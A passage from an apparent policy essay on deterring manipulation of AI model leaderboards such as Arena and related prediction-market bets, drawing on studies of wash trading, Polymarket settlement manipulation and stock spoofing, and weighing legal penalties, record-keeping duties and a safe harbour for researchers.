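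The traders also had a particular reason to fake volume, because crypto platforms often reward active users with free tokens and Polymarket had reportedly considered issuing one. *A Game of NFTs* (La Morgia, Mei and colleagues, 2023) shows how strongly such rewards matter in the wash trading of NFTs, digital tokens that each represent a unique item. About 80% of the operations that farmed a marketplace's rewards made money, while half of those that tried to resell an item at an inflated price lost money. On LooksRare, which paid such rewards, wash trades made up more than 84% of volume. If a reward attracts cheating, removing the reward may work better than threatening legal penalties.

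### A rule change that ended a manipulation

In February 2026 Polymarket launched a contract that paid out if Bitcoin's price rose over a five-minute window. Dai, Jia and Yu (2026) found in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* that large Bitcoin orders then began to arrive on the exchange Binance in the last ten seconds of each window, and that prices partly reversed soon after. When the late orders ran against a side that the market had given at least a 90% chance, that side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in normal windows.

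Researchers identified 821 wallets, out of about 243,000, that together made $8.2 million in the manipulated windows over two months, or about $10,000 each. They chose the wallets by profit, so some may belong to lucky or skilful traders. But the same wallets only broke even in the other windows, which makes luck or general skill a weaker explanation.

In August Polymarket began to settle the five-minute contract on an average price, soon taken over the final 60 seconds, instead of the price at a single instant. Applying the same rule for identifying wallets to the 79 days before the change, Dai and colleagues found 921 that had made a total of $7.4 million. Over an equally long period afterwards, those wallets made $8,000 in total. The contract's design evidently mattered, because a fifteen-minute contract with the original settlement rule had shown only a 7% rise in late orders, compared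 with about 50% for the five-minute one. Publicity may also have deterred some traders, since Bloomberg had reported the study in July.

This is good evidence that a rule change can stop manipulation, but weaker evidence that penalties can't, because traders with anonymous offshore accounts had little to fear from the law. The same rule change would be less effective for bets on Arena, because a late Bitcoin purchase moves the price for a few seconds, while a fake vote stays in a model's record until Arena removes it. If exchanges settled bets on a model's average score over a week, a bettor would have to start earlier and keep the fake votes hidden for longer. That would help Arena, but it wouldn't make the attack impossible.

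### Spoofing after new legal risks

Stock markets offer a more direct test of whether legal risk changes behaviour. *Does High Frequency Market Manipulation Harm Market Quality?* (Brogaard, Li and Yang, 2023) studied 127 Canadian stocks in 2010 and 2011, using data that tracked each trader's orders. About half also traded in the United States, where American regulators could pursue manipulators, and the rest served as a comparison group.

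To find spoofing, the team looked for traders who placed a large order within a second of a smaller order in the opposite direction, and cancelled the large order within a second of the smaller one being completed or cancelled. The large order also had to improve on the best price available, and the trader could not have traded in its direction during the same second. The average stock had 128 such attempts a day, of which about five succeeded.

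In the five days after the SEC announced a manipulation case, spoofing in the cross-listed stocks fell by 0.19 standard deviations relative to the other stocks. The relative fall was 1.26 standard deviations around the passage of the Dodd-Frank Act. Both results suggest that traders respond to legal risk, even when the case is against someone else.

The Dodd-Frank result needs some caution. Brogaard and colleagues measured the change from 20 May 2010, when the bill passed the Senate, partly because spoofing visibly fell after that date. Their data began on 3 May, so the period before the vote was short, and it included the "flash crash" of 6 May, when American share prices briefly collapsed. The act's explicit ban on spoofing covered futures rather than shares, so any effect on share traders came from its other provisions or from a general fear of regulators. The result for the SEC's announcements,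 based on 12 cases, is more convincing but covers only the five days after each announcement.

Spoofing also persisted. A 2024 article on the CLS Blue Sky Blog calls it a "pervasive problem" despite years of increasing enforcement. Prosecutors were still bringing cases in 2026, including one against a fund founder who faced up to five years in prison, according to the blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses Parallel DOJ and SEC Spoofing Actions*.

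AI labs resemble these stock traders more than anonymous voters do. They are known companies with lawyers who read about enforcement cases, and they expect to launch many more models. A few well-publicised penalties might therefore change how labs enter models on Arena. A bettor using a new wallet and fake accounts has less reason to heed those penalties.

### Finding the people responsible

Arena lets people vote without proving who they are, and Polymarket's offshore site lets them bet with a crypto wallet and no identity check. Kalshi does check its customers' identities. Dubach's *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets* describes a wallet whose owner made more than $150,000 by predicting when Google would launch Gemini 3.0, then another $1.15 million on Google's "Year in Search" rankings. Observers suspected that the owner had inside information, but nobody had publicly identified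 them when Dubach wrote.

Bettors often lose their anonymity when they try to spend their winnings. One account turned $33,934 in bets on Maduro's removal into $436,759, and the analysis firm Chainalysis traced the proceeds to mainstream American exchanges. The authorities have since charged Van Dyke over bets on that event and Spagnuolo over bets on Google's rankings. Researchers can also follow a wallet on the blockchain. One AI system found the wallet used for the Google bets again after its owner changed the username, as well as other accounts that were "oddly good at predicting OpenAI launch dates". Predicting well is not an offence, though, and in a vote-rigging case investigators would still have to connect the wallet to the votes.

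That connection depends on Arena's logs. The CFTC can subpoena them, but it first needs a reason to suspect wrongdoing, and Arena may not want to publicise an attack that makes its ranking look unreliable. The law could require operators to keep voting records for a fixed period and to report suspected rigging, much as New York requires crypto exchanges to hand over their transaction records. Operators could send the records to a regulator in confidence, which would protect voters' privacy and avoid showing attackers how the filters work.

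Legal penalties would be harder to enforce against foreign labs, even though those labs are easy to identify. An American court can fine a Chinese company over claims it makes to American customers, but may be unable to collect if the company has no assets in the United States. Penalties that reached only domestic labs would put them at a disadvantage against foreign rivals that kept cheating. Arena can remove any lab's model, wherever the lab is based, so disclosure duties would be easier to apply evenly if Arena made them a condition of listing.

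The CFTC is also small. It had about 700 employees in 2024, compared with about 5,000 at the SEC, and only some of them work on enforcement. Its workload has grown too. Dai and colleagues note that monthly trading on Kalshi and Polymarket rose from under $5 billion in September 2025 to about $24 billion in April 2026. A leaderboard bet worth $22,300 would not necessarily be too small to pursue, since the CFTC pursued Santos over a smaller sum after the exchange referred his trades. Dubach reports that Kalshi completed more than 200 investigations of its own in a year. Federal prosecutors can also help. Jay Clayton, the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan, answered "No" in February 2026 when asked whether prediction-market traders were beyond the reach of fraud law.

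These obstacles are greatest in cases against bettors. In a case against an American lab, the defendant's identity is rarely in doubt, and the hard part is proving what the lab did.

### What liability could discourage

A ban on dishonest votes could deter people who look for weaknesses in leaderboards. Huang and colleagues' work led Arena to strengthen its defences, and Cohere's researchers secretly entered the same model twice and learned how much luck affects scores. Under a strict law, a lawyer might have advised both teams to stop, or at least to avoid the live site.

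A safe harbour could exempt researchers who test a leaderboard's defences from penalties if they meet set conditions. They might have to register the test with a regulator or university beforehand, limit the number of votes, place no bets and give Arena a list of the votes to delete. Registration would stop a cheat from claiming to be a researcher after getting caught. The exemption should not depend on Arena's permission, since an operator could refuse its critics. In 2022 the US Justice Department set a partial precedent when it told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking statute. That policy does not bind private plaintiffs, and a later administration can withdraw it, so an exemption in the law itself would be safer.

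Legal penalties could also deter honest testing before release. A lab that tries 20 variants to find the best one might test fewer if a prosecutor could later call the search a scheme. Vague rules would make this worse. Brogaard and colleagues suggest that regulators deliberately keep the definition of spoofing ambiguous to discourage it, but ambiguity also worries honest traders who have ordinary reasons to cancel orders. For private variants, the law could avoid most of this problem by allowing any number of tests and punishing only false statements about them. Labs would lose a little secrecy, and readers might wrongly treat a high count as a sign of cheating. These drawbacks seem modest, especially if Arena also based its public scores only on votes cast after release.

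The most serious side effect would be labs leaving public leaderboards. They could then design their own tests, grade their own models and publish whichever comparisons look best, and buyers would know even less than they do from Arena. The crypto market gives some reason for concern. New York strictly supervised the few exchanges it licensed, but they handled less than 3% of ordinary crypto trading in 2022.

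Labs do have a reason to stay on Arena, since a rank that thousands of strangers helped decide is more persuasive than a company's own chart. Lawmakers could also remove much of the incentive to leave by applying the disclosure duty to any advertised comparative score, whether it came from Arena or the company's own staff, instead of to the leaderboard. The company would then have to name the exact model, say who graded it and state how many versions it had tried.
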